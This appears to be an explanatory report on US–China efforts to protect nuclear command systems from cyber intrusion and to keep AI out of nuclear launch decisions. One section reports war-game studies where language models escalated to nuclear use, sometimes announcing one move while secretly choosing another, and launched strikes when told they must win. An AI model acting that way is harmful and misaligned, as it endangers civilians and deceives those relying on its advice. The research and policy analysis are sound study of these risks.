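A ban on intrusions would make them rarer, but it could also make each one more alarming. In an invented example, the rival is preparing an attack in 10% of crises and only spying in the other 90%. In either case, the defender may find an implant, which is code that an intruder has hidden in the command system. The defender finds one in 80% of the crises where the rival is preparing an attack and in 40% of those where it is only spying. A pledge reduces that 40% to 5% but has no effect on a rival preparing an attack.

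| In 1,000 crises | Without the pledge | With the pledge |
|---|---|---|
| Implants found when the rival is preparing an attack | 80 | 80 |
| Implants found when the rival is only spying | 360 | 45 |
| All implants found | 440 | 125 |
| Chance that a discovered implant means attack | 18% | 64% |

Without the pledge, 80 of the 440 discovered implants (18%) come from a rival preparing an attack, compared with 80 of 125 (64%) with it. The rival's attack plans are the same in both cases, but with the pledge, an implant is stronger evidence that the rival is preparing an attack because most of the less dangerous explanations have been removed.

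Whether this makes war less likely depends on how leaders respond. If a leader treats every implant as an attack, the pledge would reduce that leader's mistakes from 360 to 45. Without the pledge, a more cautious leader who acts only when an attack is more likely than not would never act because of an implant alone. With it, that leader would act all 125 times and be wrong 45 times. The 80 correct warnings might be worth those mistakes if acting means moving missiles to safety, but 45 mistaken launches would be catastrophic.

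The result also depends on the pledge stopping spies but not attackers. If the pledge also reduced discoveries in attack cases from 80% to 10%, 10 discoveries would come from attack cases and 45 from spying, and the chance of attack would return to 18%. But a country that has decided to attack is unlikely to worry about breaking a promise. A pledge would therefore work better with a way to ask about a discovered implant before acting, as the notification version would provide. Being able to ask matters even more if some of the remaining implants belong to a third country that never made the promise.

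### What AI adds

AI is a secondary topic in the Carnegie–SIIS study. The study raises the concern that, as countries add AI to their warning and command systems, operators may understand them less well. An operator who cannot explain why a program reported a missile would find it harder to tell whether the program had failed or someone had tampered with it. The study therefore expects AI to raise the risk of accidents that look like attacks.

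Fear of hackers could encourage governments to use more AI. A government that no longer trusts its command system might use software to analyze warnings or support decisions more quickly, but flaws in that software could give intruders new ways in. The paper cites Dead Hand, a system Moscow developed in the late 1970s and early 1980s to launch nuclear weapons automatically in extreme circumstances, as an example of how protecting a nuclear force can create new risks.

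None of the study's proposed commitments is specifically about AI. A ban on hacking into a nuclear command system would apply whether a person or an AI system wrote the code. It would not limit the AI that a country put into its own warning system. Limiting that AI would require a separate commitment about how each government makes its own nuclear decisions.

### Why the governments resisted

The accounts of official objections come from the project's experts, not from the governments. Perkovich and colleagues reported that Washington wanted China to acknowledge publicly that it had offensive cyber forces and to be willing to discuss their use. China described its military cyber units as defensive and called for a peaceful cyberspace. Some American experts saw this as bad faith. Others suspected that China's leaders did not supervise their hackers closely enough and that China's silence hid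 the problem.

Beijing wanted Washington to admit that US cyber capabilities were superior and that US strategy could threaten China's ability to retaliate. Changes in American policy had increased this concern. By 2018, US Cyber Command had adopted "persistent engagement", a policy of confronting adversaries in cyberspace every day, and a presidential directive had reportedly made offensive operations easier to approve. American officials said the purpose was still defensive. Washington would also have found it awkward to acknowledge that it could not escape Chinese retaliation, because allies in Asia might then doubt that it would risk American cities to defend them.

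Each government was asking the other to begin with a difficult admission. They also disagreed about how to build trust. Chinese officials thought the two sides had to trust each other before sharing details about their military capabilities, and some saw requests for those details as another form of spying. American officials thought concrete acts of restraint would create trust. Earlier talks had not lasted. China and the United States set up a cybersecurity working group in 2013, but it ended after the United States indicted five Chinese military officers. Their joint staffs began a dialogue in 2017 and suspended it in 2018.

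The authors jointly rejected preconditions for talks about offensive cyber operations. They noted that China had publicly acknowledged having military cyber capabilities, which it could use for attacks. They also suggested that the United States ease Chinese fears by acknowledging that it could not escape nuclear retaliation, but they linked American restraint to China not using force to change borders.

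Both governments also had a strong interest in spying on each other's nuclear command systems. Code inside one might show that the other side was preparing to launch, or that an alarming troop movement was only a precaution. Acton explains that satellites in low orbit cannot realistically watch one place continuously, while cyber surveillance might. Giving up this intelligence could make a government more nervous in a crisis. But the other government could be frightened if it discovered the code, so the spying would reassure only while it stayed secret.

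The proposal conflicted even more directly with war plans. Acton observed in 2018 that Chinese, Russian and American military thinking increasingly emphasized threats to command networks, including those shared by nuclear and conventional forces. If China used one network for both kinds of missiles, a ban on attacking it would also protect the conventional missiles aimed at American ships. China would then have an incentive to connect more conventional weapons to protected systems, and the United States could do the same with its satellites. Separate networks for nuclear forces would reduce this problem, but they would cost money and make it easier to identify which equipment matters most for nuclear war.

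For these reasons, and because relations were poor, Acton wrote in 2018 that reciprocal limits on the weapons that threaten shared command systems were a "nonstarter". He recommended that a senior Pentagon official make sure that war plans and purchases accounted for the risk of accidental escalation. Two years later, he still thought an agreement would be extremely difficult to reach, but he raised the possibility of a pledge against cyber operations on nuclear forces and command systems. He made this proposal as an outside analyst and accepted that inspectors could not verify compliance. The pledge would instead depend on each country's fear that the other would discover a violation and respond in kind.

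That threat would favor the country that is better at finding and identifying intruders, and Chinese experts in the Carnegie–SIIS talks believed that China was weaker at this. Retaliation would also mean entering the violator's command system, the danger the pledge was supposed to reduce. Acton more modestly suggested that heads of state or government promise to decide personally on any such operation, much like the high-level authorization in the joint study.

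### US–Soviet precedents

The United States and the Soviet Union reached several related agreements during the Cold War, but none was a general promise not to attack command systems. The U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* (1971) dealt with accidents and false alarms. Each country promised to notify the other immediately if its missile-warning systems detected unidentified objects, or if there were signs of interference with those systems or their communications, but only when this could create a risk of nuclear war between them. They were to send urgent messages mainly over the hotline between their capitals.

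A similar rule between the United States and China would resemble the study's notification proposal but require less. The 1971 agreement did not require either side to admit responsibility, withdraw from a network or stop spying. A country could report interference without knowing who had caused it, which would be useful if a third country had planted the code. However, a government might not want to reveal a problem with its warning system, especially to the country it suspected.

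The second precedent protected spying to verify arms limits. In the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972), the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to interfere with each other's "national technical means" of verification, meaning satellites and other intelligence equipment. The treaty also created a commission where they could discuss unintended interference. An interim agreement on offensive missiles, excerpted by the National Academies, contained the same promise.

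This promise benefited both countries because each needed working satellites to count the other's missiles. It protected intelligence collection, whereas a US–China ban on network intrusions would restrict it. The older rule also covered only equipment used to monitor the treaty, not every warning radar or command post. It would be easier to adapt to satellites than to a whole command system, but China and the United States have no treaty limiting their nuclear forces for those satellites to monitor.

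New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, continued the same kind of protection. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* (2026) explains that the promise not to interfere gave each country confidence that the other was not attacking systems that would warn of a nuclear strike. The treaty expired on February 5, 2026, so analysts may now be more likely to suspect an attack if a warning satellite stops working. The article recommends a new mutual promise not to interfere.

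American and Soviet negotiators worked out the 1971 agreement alongside their talks on limiting nuclear weapons, whereas China and the United States had no comparable negotiations in 2021. One American-Soviet working group dealt with sharing information after an incident and another with improving the hotline. Acton points out that the hotline had been a modest first step after the Cuban missile crisis, and that decades later Washington and Moscow were inspecting each other's missiles. The precedent supports starting with notification, but it does not show that a broad pledge would follow.

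### The 2015 cyber pledge

China and the United States already had one bilateral cyber pledge. In September 2015, Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support cyber theft of intellectual property to give its companies a commercial advantage. American officials had long accused China of such theft.

Compliance with the agreement is disputed. Acton cites a 2018 assessment by the US National Counterintelligence and Security Center, which found that there was less Chinese cyber activity than before the agreement and that most of it was aimed at defense contractors with security clearances or at technology and communications companies. He concludes that China had largely stopped hacking for commercial gain. Perkovich and colleagues reported in 2021 that people in both countries, especially the United States, alleged that the agreement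 was no longer being kept.

Even Acton's more favorable reading is uncertain. The agreement may not have caused the fall in activity, and hackers may have become harder to detect. The shift in targets is also hard to interpret, because someone who steals aircraft designs from a defense contractor may want to help the military, a Chinese manufacturer or both. The pledge depended on the intruder's purpose, which investigators find hardest to establish.

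The 2015 agreement also required less than a ban on entering nuclear command systems would. Obama and Xi did not give up spying for national security, and the list of Chinese targets in 2018 suggests that this spying continued. A nuclear command pledge would require both governments to stop collecting some of the military intelligence they value most. If the pledge banned every intrusion, investigators would not have to prove why someone had entered the system, as they must under the 2015 agreement, but they would still have to find out who did it.

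## 2021–2024: the case for keeping AI out of nuclear launch decisions

The Carnegie–SIIS study dealt with what each country's hackers might do to the other's nuclear command system. The Brookings–Tsinghua teams reached an understanding that humans, not AI-enabled systems, must keep control of the final decision to use nuclear weapons and be responsible for it. Ryan Hass and Colin Kahl reported this for Brookings in April 2024. The teams probably reached the understanding after 2020, because Allen did not list it among the points that both affirmed that year.

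Hass and Kahl concluded that AI should be kept out of nuclear launch decisions but did not explain why. The arguments for this come mostly from analysts writing on their own behalf. Several of these arguments depend on machines making mistakes, so they would be weaker if machines improved.

### False alarms

In September 1983, a Soviet watch officer, Stanislav Petrov, received sensor warnings that the United States had fired five intercontinental missiles, which would land in perhaps 20 minutes. The warnings were false, caused by sunlight reflecting off unusual clouds. Petrov reasoned that a real American attack would be much larger, because five missiles would barely damage the Soviet nuclear force and would invite retaliation. He did not recommend a response.

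Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* uses this case and two others to argue against letting AI make the launch decision. During the 1962 Cuban missile crisis, almost all of President Kennedy's advisers recommended air strikes on Soviet positions in Cuba, but he chose a naval quarantine and quiet diplomacy. In November 1983, NATO forces loaded dummy warheads onto aircraft in an exercise called Able Archer, and the Soviets readied real ones in response. The American general Leonard Perroots advised his superiors not to respond in kind. Each time, someone departed from the prevailing doctrine. The essay concludes that an AI system trained on that doctrine might have chosen to attack, or at least recommended a nuclear alert.

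The author also concludes that the ban should cover conventional strikes on nuclear-capable weapons, since bombing Cuba could have led to nuclear war. This goes well beyond what the two teams accepted.

These cases prove that warnings can be wrong and that a person can catch the error, but not how often people do so, because every known close call ended without nuclear war. No AI system took part in any of them, so how one would have behaved is guesswork. The Cuban case also shows human error, since Kennedy had to overrule nearly all his advisers. The author concedes that very good AI might have recommended restraint, perhaps more reliably than some humans.

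Real attacks are so rare that most alarms can be false even when a sensor is very accurate. In an invented example, the chance of an attack is 1 in 100,000 each time a warning system checks. The system detects 99% of real attacks and raises a false alarm in 0.1% of the checks when there is no attack. Over 10 million checks, it would detect 99 of 100 attacks but also raise about 10,000 false alarms, so only about 1% of its alarms would be real.

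| Illustrative case, per 10 million checks | Correct alarms | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 99 | 10,000 | 1% |
| One sensor with a tenth as many false alarms | 99 | 1,000 | 9% |
| Two independent sensors that must agree | 98 | 10 | 91% |
| One sensor in a crisis, with a 1-in-1,000 chance of attack | 9,900 | 9,990 | 50% |

Adding a second sensor helps far more than improving the first, but only if the two fail for different reasons. In November 1979, a training tape caused a false alarm when it got into an operational American warning computer. Herbert Lin (2025) points out in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* that a realistic training tape supplies all the sensor data that a real attack would produce. An AI system combining those data would almost certainly have judged the attack real. If one tape feeds both sensors, their agreement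 adds no evidence, and the chance that the attack is real falls back to about 1%. Someone has to look outside the sensor data to discover the mistake.

The same arithmetic applies to people. An officer who relayed every alarm and a president who always believed him would do no better than a machine. Programmers could also build the rarity of attacks into the software, which would then not launch after a single alarm. So the example is mainly a case against acting on an alarm alone. It is a case against AI in particular if people can get information that the software lacks, such as the answer to a hotline call.

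### Events missing from the training data

Nobody has training data from a nuclear war between two nuclear-armed countries, so developers would have to train a launch system on simulations, which contain only the situations that somebody thought to include. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) lists this as one of the technical barriers to automated launch. Another is that a rival could feed the system misleading data, and engineers have found it very hard to make AI resist such manipulation.

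Testing would not remove the problem. Lin explains that an advanced system stores what it has learned as a vast set of numbers, so people generally cannot work out why it reached a conclusion and can recognize a bad answer only by comparing it with the correct one. Developers can make that comparison for a program that predicts when a missile part will fail, but not for one that decides whether to start a nuclear war.

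Like AI systems, human leaders have no experience of nuclear war, and they rehearse with exercises that other people wrote. The argument for relying on them is that they can draw on general knowledge when something unfamiliar happens, as Petrov did. This advantage may be shrinking, because accounts of Petrov are probably in the training data of current language models. A model could well repeat his reasoning that a real attack would involve more than five missiles, but it might still fail if the next false alarm looks nothing like the one in 1983.

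### Speed

Leaders have traditionally had roughly 15 to 30 minutes to verify an incoming strike and decide how to respond. According to AI Frontiers, missiles that maneuver around sensors and defenses could cut that to less than 10 minutes. People with so little time tend to settle on the first ideas they hear. Some of the most dangerous options in the Cuban Missile Crisis came up in its first days, and Kennedy's advisers had time to discard them.

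An automated launch would save the minutes that a president spends deciding, but in those minutes somebody might discover that sunlight or a training tape had caused a false warning. AI could instead speed up the steps before the decision. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) raises the possibility that faster analysis of warning data would leave leaders more time to decide and de-escalate, although AI could also report an attack that was not happening.

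A country can also reduce its need to decide quickly. If its leaders are confident that enough weapons would survive a first strike, they can wait to see whether a reported attack is real. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that such confidence also gives countries less reason to take dangerous risks with nuclear AI. Lin points out that a country without missiles in silos would not need to launch on warning to save them, but China has been building more silos.

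### Responsibility

The Brookings–Tsinghua wording requires humans to be responsible for the decision as well as to control it. A system that made fewer mistakes than any president would ease the worry about false alarms, but nobody could hold it to account. Lin adds that the decision calls for wisdom, compassion and mercy. He thinks people who do not genuinely fear nuclear war are probably the wrong people to make the decision, and he doubts that computers will acquire such qualities soon. A human decision-maker also gives the rival government somebody to call.

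Responsibility can become a formality, though. Lin imagines a fully automated process that begins with satellite data and ends with a high-confidence recommendation to the leader. The leader would still make the decision and be responsible for it, but would have only the information in the machine's output.

The AI Frontiers commentary argues that the debate over AI in nuclear launch decisions distracts from more likely dangers, because no political leader would surrender the most important decision of his life. On this view, Biden and Xi easily agreed in Lima to rule out AI launch decisions because neither would have considered them anyway. The commentary cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the Chinese military published, none of which involved nuclear decisions. This is weak evidence about secret programs, which the military would be unlikely to advertise.

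### Fear that the other side has automated

Even if no leader wants to automate launch, each may suspect the other of doing so. If Chinese leaders believed that American software could order a strike within seconds of a sensor fault, they might move their missiles out of base earlier in a crisis or automate part of their own response. American officials would see those steps and could conclude the same about China. Edward Geist, a RAND researcher, said in a 2018 World Economic Forum article that new AI capabilities might make people think they would lose if they hesitated.

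Some governments might even want to encourage the suspicion. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) summarizes experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that a nuclear threat can be more credible when an automated system backs it, because humans have less control over whether to carry it out. Governments that promised each other to keep humans in control would give up that advantage.

But neither government could check whether the other kept the promise. Lin notes that satellites could show a rival building silos and submarines, whereas software runs indoors and a determined government could disguise its purpose even from inspectors. He concludes that no agreement limiting AI in nuclear command could be verified, and that countries should rely on their own restraint instead. The promise might still reassure a rival who believes that leaders have selfish reasons to keep it. If the AI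 Frontiers commentary is right that Xi and American presidents would never share this power, the promise would change their behavior little but would be easier to believe.

### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have tested how large language models, the technology behind chatbots, behave in simulated crises. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues had five models play eight countries in war games that began with neutral conditions, an invasion or a cyberattack. According to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), all five were prone to sudden escalation and none de-escalated over the course of a game. Nuclear use was rare. In another early study, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a US–China war game without nuclear options and found that the models could be more aggressive.

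Payne, a strategy researcher at King's College London, ran 21 games in 2026 between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. The models led two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

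Payne also added accidents. A nuclear-level move had a 5–15% chance of becoming one to three steps more severe, and only the side that made the move learned that the change was accidental. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and accidents twice turned a less extreme move by GPT-5.2 into all-out war.

The game's rules gave a model that was trying to win a reason to escalate, which helps explain the violence. The side that took the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the difference between the two sides' actions, and a large enough lead won the game. A real leader worried about his country's survival would weigh that incentive very differently. No people played the game for comparison.

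In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) made the incentive to launch even stronger. Nine models advised a country on the last move of a board game against an opponent that could not retaliate, so launching guaranteed victory. Touchent told them they had to win and did not mention civilians. Even when the country was already winning, GPT-5.2, Mistral Large 3, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek V3.2 launched in all 30 English runs. Claude Opus 4.6 never did. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of the English runs but in none of the Japanese ones. With the prompt kept in English, Sonnet launched 93% of the time when told to reason in English and 37% when told to reason in Japanese.

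The largest of these studies, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), found much less nuclear use. It asked eight models multiple-choice questions based on 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation in a crisis. The researchers varied which country the models were deciding for and asked every question five times, collecting about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, each model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers but threatened to use them in 8–22%. The models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons most often when deciding for North Korea (31%) and least often for the United States (10%). In a smaller follow-up, a quarter of the answers for China cited its no-first-use pledge.

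GPT-5.2 took part in all three of the 2026 studies, and its results depended heavily on the setup:

| Setup | How often GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons |
|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues: one multiple-choice question about a crisis | Under 2% of answers |
| Payne: game without a deadline | 17% of games |
| Payne: game with a deadline | 100% of games |
| Touchent: one move against a defenseless opponent, already winning, in English | 100% of runs |

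The rates are not directly comparable, since a model has many chances to use a weapon during a game but only one when answering a question. But they show why a single percentage is weak evidence of what a model would do in a real crisis. The models were also general-purpose products answering text prompts, while a military would probably build a launch system from other software and connect it to real sensors. Payne writes that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions.

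The studies are more useful as evidence about reliability. Jensen and colleagues got the same answer all five times for only 43% of the crisis questions. For 24%, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asked such a model for advice might get a nuclear threat on one attempt and a diplomatic note on the next. This is a good reason to distrust the advice, but the Brookings–Tsinghua understanding does not restrict its use.

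### Automated retaliation as insurance

The main argument for automation is that it would remove an enemy's temptation to prevent retaliation by killing a country's leaders in a surprise strike, because the system would retaliate without them. Leaders who trusted the system would also have less reason to fire on a doubtful warning, because waiting would no longer risk losing the ability to respond.

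The Soviet Dead Hand, also called Perimeter, was such a system. Its sensors monitored for the ground shocks, light and air pressure of nuclear explosions. If the Soviet leadership was dead, Perimeter would fire command rockets, which would broadcast launch codes to the surviving missiles from about 30 miles up. Blair (1993) described how US intelligence tracked two Soviet missiles launched 40 minutes apart on November 13, 1984, in what looked like an ordinary test but was an exercise of the system. According to Beudot's *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand*, Perimeter went on duty in 1985.

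Accounts differ on how automatic Perimeter was. Blair wrote that it allowed thousands of warheads to launch automatically once the top commanders were dead or out of action. Beudot describes three duty officers, and Gizmodo describes one person in an underground bunker who could launch the whole arsenal. If a person made the final decision, Perimeter might have satisfied the Brookings–Tsinghua understanding, even though an officer cut off from his government would have had very little information. The understanding does not specify which human must decide or what that person must know.

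Moscow also limited Perimeter's value by keeping it secret for years, since a system can't deter an enemy who doesn't know it exists. Perimeter could still have reassured Soviet leaders, but they would have had to accept the risk that its sensors were wrong.

Two American deterrence specialists, Lowther and McGiffin (2019), proposed something similar in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, arguing that Russian and Chinese nuclear modernization was rapidly reducing the time American leaders would have to respond. In *Strangelove redux*, a report for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Field (2019) interpreted their solution as giving AI control of the launch button. Five years later, in War on the Rocks' *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, the two described it more cautiously as an AI-enabled command system that would partly address the problem. They cited China's nuclear expansion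 as a reason to revisit the idea, and said nobody knew whether the existing system would let a president retaliate in time.

Neither the American nor the Chinese team in the Brookings–Tsinghua talks has publicly supported such a system. Lin wrote in 2025 that no one had seriously proposed entrusting a computer with the launch decision, so he apparently did not consider the 2019 article a serious proposal. China might gain more from such a system than the United States would, because it has fewer warheads and, according to AI Frontiers, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission can order their use. But in a war over Taiwan, when explosions might be frequent and communications poor, a faulty sensor's most likely false alarm would be a strike on Beijing. Securing communications and choosing successors in advance would offer some of the same protection without letting software decide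 whether to launch.

### Safer operations, and whether human control is enough

Keeping AI out of the launch decision would still allow uses that could make nuclear weapons safer. Lin suggests that AI could flag warning signs in weapons handlers' records for human staff to review, or verify the identity of people entering a storage site by how they walk. An article in War on the Rocks (2022) argues that AI might help a country's nuclear forces survive a first strike, which would strengthen deterrence.

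Lin considers a use of AI less risky if its mistakes do little harm, people have time to review its output and can check it against the truth, and the rest of the system works without it. Predicting when parts will fail comes close to meeting these conditions, while an automatic launch meets almost none of them. The best arguments for AI in nuclear operations are therefore largely compatible with the ban.

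A more serious objection is that the ban may prevent too little. Saltini and Pan (2024), two outside analysts, argue in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* that promises of human control create a false sense of security, because a person can still approve a launch because of a machine's error. They propose that the United States and China instead agree on a numerical limit, such as keeping the risk of an accidental launch below 1 in 10 million per year. Regulators limit the risk of large radiation releases from nuclear power plants in a similar way.

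To apply it, engineers would trace each error through the safeguards that could stop it. For example, suppose software reports a nonexistent attack once every 10 years. Backup systems miss 1 in 100 such errors, operators miss 1 in 100 of those that remain, and the leader orders a launch in 1 in 1,000 of the cases that get through. These invented figures give a risk of 1 in 100 million per year, well within the limit. If the operators trust the software so much that they miss half of the errors instead, the risk rises to 1 in 2 million per year, five times the limit, even though a human still makes the final decision.

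The method would need realistic figures for how people behave in a nuclear crisis, and such figures barely exist. Saltini and Pan accept that governments may be unable to estimate the risk with confidence, or may find that even the lowest achievable risk is too high. Governments also could not check a limit of 1 in 10 million per year against experience, because nuclear weapons have existed for only about 80 years.

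## 2021–2024: how the two governments reached the Lima statement

In 2021, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a US government panel, recommended that Washington publicly promise that only humans would authorize the use of nuclear weapons, and that it press China and Russia to do the same. The commissioners gave their reasons in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, a chapter of their report. US policy already required the president's explicit authorization, so the promise would not change how American forces worked. The commissioners hoped it would ease fears of a surprise American strike launched by AI and encourage other countries to follow.

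The commissioners accepted that nobody could verify such promises but still expected them to help, because a government has less reason to automate its launch decisions if it believes its rivals are not automating theirs. They were unsure that China shared the concern. Chinese representatives in Track II dialogues had been "hesitant" to say that China would make an equivalent commitment. The commissioners did not name the dialogues, so the representatives may not have been the Tsinghua participants. If they were, the Chinese team's position changed before April 2024, when Hass and Kahl reported the Brookings–Tsinghua understanding.

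If neither China nor Russia agreed, the commissioners wanted the United States to lead an international pressure campaign condemning both.

### The promises of 2022

Britain made its promise first, when its defense AI strategy of June 2022 committed it to keeping "human political control" of its nuclear weapons at all times, according to the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. In July, France, Britain and the United States jointly promised to maintain human control and involvement for "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. They made this promise in *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022), a working paper for a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

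The US Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* followed in October with nearly the same wording for the president's decisions, including decisions to stop using nuclear weapons. The commission had asked only for a promise about who authorizes nuclear use, so the three governments went further by including the word "informing".

The Pentagon could make this promise fairly easily. It wrote in the same passage that US forces could withstand an initial attack and that the president would have time for full deliberation in the most plausible scenarios. A country with fewer weapons, and less confidence that they would survive an attack, might find the promise harder to make.

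China would have had trouble endorsing the joint paper even if it liked the sentence on human control, because the paper also called for openness about nuclear policy and budgets and a voluntary halt to producing material for nuclear weapons. In its posture review, the Pentagon complained about China's lack of transparency and urged it to halt this production.

### The sentence that disappeared in 2023

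In February 2023, the State Department issued a declaration on military AI at a summit in The Hague. Its non-binding guidelines included one that all states should adopt the 2022 promise on nuclear decisions. Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy* lists 12 guidelines in that first version. The final *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy* (2023), published in November, has ten and does not mention nuclear weapons.

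Bonnie Jenkins, the department's ambassador for arms control, explained the change that month. According to Breaking Defense, she said that many governments had welcomed the statement, but that consultations had shown the subject needed much more discussion. The department removed the statement to keep it from becoming a "stumbling block" to endorsing the rest. Jenkins did not name the governments that objected.

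The department also weakened a guideline on people's role in using military AI. In the February version, it asked personnel to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", but in the November version it asks only for "appropriate care". Steene and Jenks (2023) explain in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* that the declaration covers intelligence analysis, decision support and payroll as well as weapons. Steene, a Pentagon adviser, helped develop the declaration.

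Thirty-two states had endorsed the declaration by November 1, and the number later rose to 55. China was not among them, even after the nuclear sentence was dropped.

### Woodside, Geneva and Seoul

Shortly before Biden and Xi met at Woodside, California, in November 2023, Patrick, Magnier and Wang reported in the South China Morning Post, citing two unnamed sources, that the two presidents were about to pledge a ban on AI in autonomous weapons such as drones and in the control of nuclear warheads. Specialists questioned the word "ban" because neither government had shown any willingness to accept a binding limit, and an American official said before the summit that he did not expect an agreement on AI.

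The presidents made no such pledge. Biden instead announced that experts from both countries would discuss the risks and safety of AI. The unnamed sources may have been describing a proposal that one side wanted, or may have been wrong. Neither government's account of the Lima meeting a year later included a ban on AI in drones.

On May 2, 2024, shortly before those experts met, Paul Dean, a State Department official, publicly invited China and Russia to declare that humans would keep control of nuclear weapons. American officials hoped such a declaration could be an early result of the AI talks, according to *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Camp and Bachman, 2025), a report from Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons lab. China's ambassador to the UN, Zhang Jun, had already said in March that "relevant weapon systems"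 should be under human control at all times, but he did not specifically mention launch decisions.

The talks took place in Geneva that month. The American delegation included officials from the National Security Council, the State Department and the Commerce Department. China sent officials from its foreign ministry, its science, industry and planning agencies, its internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office. Camp and Bachman list no one from either country's defense ministry. Their lists may be incomplete, but these delegations look better suited to discussing general AI safety than nuclear command.

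Afterward, the Americans publicly complained about China's "misuse of AI", and the Chinese about American "restrictions and pressures", which Camp and Bachman take to mean the export controls that limit China's access to advanced chips. China also wanted the United Nations to lead on global rules for AI, a role the Americans did not mention. In The Diplomat's *Can China and the US Find Common Ground*, two outside analysts noted that the meeting had produced no agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command, and they thought a formal pact on keeping humans in the loop was "highly implausible".

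In late August 2024, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, discussed AI risk with Xi in Beijing. A few days later, a second summit on military AI, in Seoul, issued the Blueprint for Action, which repeated the 2022 promise almost word for word. Sixty countries signed it, including the United States, the United Kingdom and France, but China and Russia, the other two permanent members of the UN Security Council, did not (Future of Life Institute, 2025).

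At Sullivan's press briefing in Lima, a reporter said that China had refused to sign the Seoul document, and Sullivan did not dispute it (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting*, 2024). But the document dealt with military AI in general, so the refusal does not prove that China objected to the nuclear sentence.

### Three accounts of one meeting

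Biden and Xi met in Lima on November 16, 2024, and each government issued its own account instead of a joint text. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) reported that both men had affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024) uses almost identical wording in English, but in a shorter passage. About three and a half hours later, the ministry posted a fuller account, *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024).

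| | White House readout | First Chinese readout | Later Chinese overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | The leaders "affirmed" the need | The leaders "stressed" the need | The leaders "affirmed" the need |
| Risks of AI systems | The leaders affirmed the need to address them | No mention | The leaders affirmed the need to deal with them |
| Military AI | Develop it "in a prudent and responsible manner" | No mention | Adopt "a prudent and responsible attitude" when developing it |

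The omissions in the first Chinese readout probably do not reflect a disagreement, since the ministry restored both points the same day. All three accounts contain the nuclear commitment in full. Sullivan called it an agreement, and the ministry listed it among the meeting's "common understandings". Neither government presented it as a treaty or a legal obligation.

All three accounts place the nuclear sentence in a passage about AI, but the sentence itself does not mention AI. Xinhua's *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024), a report by the Chinese state news agency, describes human control "instead of AI". The difference could matter for a system like the Soviet Perimeter, whose sensors and command rockets did not depend on modern AI. The official sentence would forbid such a system to make the launch decision by itself, but under Xinhua's version a government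 could argue that simple automation did not count.

The leaders affirmed human control of one decision, whether to use nuclear weapons, but other summaries make the commitment sound broader. Camp and Bachman write that the leaders agreed to avoid giving AI control of nuclear weapons systems, and later that they agreed to limit AI in nuclear command and control.

### What the statement leaves out

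The Lima wording covers much less than the promise the United States made in 2022. The table compares them at each step.

| Step | US, British and French promise of 2022 | Lima statement |
|---|---|---|
| Software warns of an attack | Human control and involvement if the step is critical | No rule |
| Software drafts options for a nuclear strike | Human control and involvement if the step is critical | No rule |
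| A leader decides whether to use nuclear weapons | Human control and involvement | Human control |
| A network carries the order to the forces | Human control and involvement if the step is critical | No rule |
| A conventional weapon attacks a warning radar | No rule | No rule |

The general call for prudence in military AI applies to the steps without a rule, but it does not specify what either military may or may not do. Those steps include early detection of threats and decision support, where all five permanent members of the Security Council see value in AI, according to the study *AI and nuclear command, control and communications* (2024). All five also favor keeping humans in the loop, but it is unclear how far they mean the same thing by it.

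The Lima statement does not define human control either. Suppose a leader in a crisis switches on a system that will launch nuclear weapons if it detects nuclear explosions in the capital and loses contact with the government. A government could call this human control because a person chose the condition and activated the system. A rival could answer that software decided whether the condition was met, possibly hours later and based on a faulty sensor. Like the Brookings–Tsinghua understanding, the statement also leaves open which human must decide, so it does not address a leader who passes launch authority to a local commander.

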